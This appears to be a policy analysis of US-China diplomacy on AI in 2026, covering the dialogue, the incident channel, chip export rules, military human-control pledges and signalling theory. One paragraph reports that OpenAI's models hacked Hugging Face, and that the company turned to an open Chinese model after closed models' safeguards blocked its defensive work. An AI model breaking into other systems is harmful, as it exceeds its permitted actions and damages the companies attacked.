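Before the leaders met, Chinese and American trade teams held talks on AI in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue. It was the first of a new series, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the New York talks to propose a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

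Trump took a different position in public. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. A few hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Human control needn't involve new rules, so Xi's remark didn't strictly contradict Trump's, and each president could tell his own public that the other agreed with him.

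The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both accounts include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

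The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. AI researchers use the term more narrowly, so a promise about "super intelligence" could cover every AI system now in use or only systems that nobody has built. The Chinese text still uses "AI", which avoids this ambiguity.

### The November chip rule

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next summit to result in the two countries sharing methods of testing advanced models and setting up the direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

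The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions six days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new measures cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The measures closed off one source of computing power, but Washington did not withdraw its earlier concession, so Chinese buyers could still get H200s under licence.

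Looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. He nevertheless met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. Ng reported that he had not done this for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The summit went ahead despite a hostile act three days earlier, just as the Moscow summit of 1972 went ahead after Nixon mined North Vietnamese ports. But Nixon and Brezhnev signed limits on their own weapons, while Xi had nothing comparable to sign in Shenzhen, so he gave up little by going ahead.

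The rule could make a later verification agreement harder to reach. The owner of a rented data centre can see how much computing power each customer uses, and a friendly government could ask for those records. If the rule pushes Chinese developers onto chips inside China, outsiders would need Beijing's permission to count them. But in Gan's model, slower growth in China's total computing power would give Washington longer to respond to secret cheating. The overall effect depends on how quickly Chinese-made chips replace the rented ones.

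### What Trump and Bessent said about Shenzhen

After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation that would hold the technology back. The two statements are compatible because undefined guardrails could be weak enough to avoid the kind of regulation he opposes.

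The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but might not break the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving every strike or ordering an operation that machines then carry out. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

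In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend the idea to conventional forces, if Beijing understands it the same way.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
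| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails | Trump said both leaders wanted "minimum guardrails" | Xinhua's report on Shenzhen doesn't mention them |
| Military AI | Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved | Xinhua reported only a general call by Xi for human control |

The September accounts match closely, but the November ones don't. In Xinhua's version of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Trump asked for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Xinhua's version omits the military understanding without denying it, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid discussing its armed forces. But because Chinese leaders never announced that promise at home, they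 can't lose face there for breaking it.

### Whether the dialogue has met

If the New York talks count, the dialogue had met once by the end of September. It's unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November it was still pending, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's account of the trip mentions a separate session.

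Neither government can verify that the other is keeping any of their agreements on AI. A rule that humans must approve attacks is especially hard to check, because it concerns software and procedures that an army could change overnight. Inspectors at a military exercise might see an officer approve a simulated attack, but they wouldn't learn whether an officer would have to approve real ones in a war.

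The incident channel has a different weakness from the others in that it requires a government to report a failure its rival may not have noticed, whereas the 1963 hotline was for crises that both leaders already knew about. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear what kind of incident would qualify. The two governments also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

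In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The US government might call the hack a private company's accident, but China might want to hear about any American model that breaks into other companies' systems, particularly if Chinese companies could be next.

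Without a definition, silence is hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious incident in China in any six months, and Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be candid or secretive. A candid government would report 80% of serious incidents, and a secretive one 20%. An alert would raise Washington's confidence that Beijing is candid from 50% to 80%. Six months of silence would lower it to 40%, and a year of silence to 31%, though there may have been no serious incident to report.

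If the two sides don't agree on which incidents are serious, a candid Beijing might report only 40% of those Washington would want to know about. An alert would then raise Washington's confidence in Beijing's candor only to 67%, while six months of silence would lower it to 47%. A shared definition would therefore make alerts more reassuring and silence more suspicious.

Unlike setting up the channel, sending a warning would embarrass the sender and, as in Ding's model of safety warnings, might reveal how advanced its systems are. A government that meant to hide its progress would be reluctant to send one.

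Sharing test methods is the part of the plan most relevant to corner-cutting. Borrowing a good test saves a developer the time of inventing one, so a rival might accept the help even with little trust. But the published agreement doesn't require developers in either country to run a test or to delay a release after failing one.

### Who decides American policy

The Trump administration could oppose global AI rules and still make a deal with China. Kratsios, who had written the memo about theft, said in September that the United States supported dialogue on super intelligence but that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two countries could inspect each other's data centres without giving the UN any power. Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" is a bigger obstacle to a deal, because it would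 rule out limits agreed with Beijing as well as global ones.

The chip dispute is harder to sort into hawks and doves. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down after Shenzhen, saying that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions. The Commerce Department had said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. If that is true, the Treasury helped restrict the chips while also leading the AI talks. An observer in Beijing might still conclude from Bessent's earlier remarks that the Treasury wants good relations and the Commerce Department doesn't.

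Domestic pressure over chip smuggling made the rule weaker evidence of hostility.

Bessent's answer that Trump decides does little to reassure Beijing, since Trump's own statements conflict. Trump also made his reassurance in Shenzhen personal, telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party had just lost seats in the midterm elections. Xi could believe Trump and still doubt what the next president would do, which is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

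### China's words and conduct

Xi's calls for human control were more consistent than Trump's statements but no more binding. Neither Xinhua's list of the September outcomes nor its report on Shenzhen includes a Chinese offer to limit training, declare chips or admit inspectors.

The calls also suited China's interests. In July Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes its pitch to developing countries as a promise to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Roytburg took this as a criticism of American chip controls, which Xi wanted loosened that week. Beijing may sincerely want both safer AI and more chips, but it would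 have made these appeals even if it cared only about the chips.

Chinese support for open models is also hard to reconcile with the promise of permanent human control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards. But in Delangue's case, an open Chinese model helped stop an attack by closed American ones, and he argued that the greater danger is a few companies and countries controlling AI. Both risks are real, but neither government has said how it would weigh them against each other.

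China's chip purchases may be better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. Stan wrote in September that the chips Washington had licensed still weren't moving. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right about the reason, Beijing is giving up computing power now to become independent later. A government racing to build superintelligence first would be more likely to buy every chip it could get.

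This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China isn't yet in such a race, but there are other explanations. Chinese companies may have hesitated because they feared Washington would cut off supplies again, or because they could rent or smuggle better chips. A country that wants to win a long race would also invest in its own factories.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and actual changes

The two leaders could have said almost everything they said about AI in 2026 whether or not they meant it. The chip rule was expensive, at least for American companies that sell chips or rent them out, but it couldn't reassure Beijing, because a US government hostile to China would also have been glad to issue it.

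| Word or deed | Kind of signal | What had changed by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's calls for human control; Trump's "minimum guardrails" | Cheap talk | No published rule or limit |
| Trump's rejection of global AI rules | Cheap talk, though it may please supporters who would object to a reversal | The United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI |
| American accusation and Chinese defence of distillation | Cheap talk unless penalties follow | No announced agreement on the practice |
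| AI dialogue | Cheap talk so far | At least one exchange, in September |
| Incident channel | Cheap talk until somebody sends a damaging warning | An agreement to create it, with no published procedure |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Cheap talk | No published text |
| American licences for H200 chips | Weak costly signal, because Nvidia profits and better chips stay banned | China could buy the chips but had ordered few |
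| China's suspension of mineral controls | Weak costly signal, because China can reverse it | The dispute over rare earths was still unresolved in November |
| American chip rule | Costly act of rivalry | Less access to rented chips abroad |
| China's low H200 orders | Costly act with an unclear motive | More reliance on Chinese chips |

The two governments changed access to technology by acting alone or through trade bargaining. The AI talks had so far produced a name, a plan to keep talking and a promise of warnings. These may be useful later, but a government planning to race could have agreed to all of them.

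### How analysts interpreted the year

American analysts mostly expected little. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of treaty ratification discussed earlier, told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete, which made bold joint action very difficult. Trump had said earlier in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". The Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but other analysts, cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

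*Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the May summit, argued instead that Xi was being friendly to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, he only partly succeeded, since the trade truce lasted but the chip controls grew tighter. Beijing could conclude that friendliness wins no concessions on chips, or that the controls would have been harsher without it.

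Chinese commentary was more hopeful. Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising and said the May meeting had made discussion more practical. In September Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A Chinese university has reasons not to contradict its government about a summit, so its optimism is weaker evidence of what officials privately expect than a complaint would have been.

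George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two countries might begin with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. This resembles Osgood's plan for small reciprocal steps and has the same weakness, since years of farm trade may not show either government whether the other would obey a limit on AI. After Shenzhen, analysts interviewed by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington would all test the détente.

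### The meeting expected in Miami

As of 5 December, Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that American officials had been planning the summit as a setting for the two leaders since at least the summer and had cut back the rest of its agenda.

Tariffs will probably take up much of the time in Miami. The two governments have proposed cutting duties on about $30 billion of imports from each other but have not completed the deal, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. That deadline gives both leaders a reason to sound friendly there, whatever they intend to do about AI.
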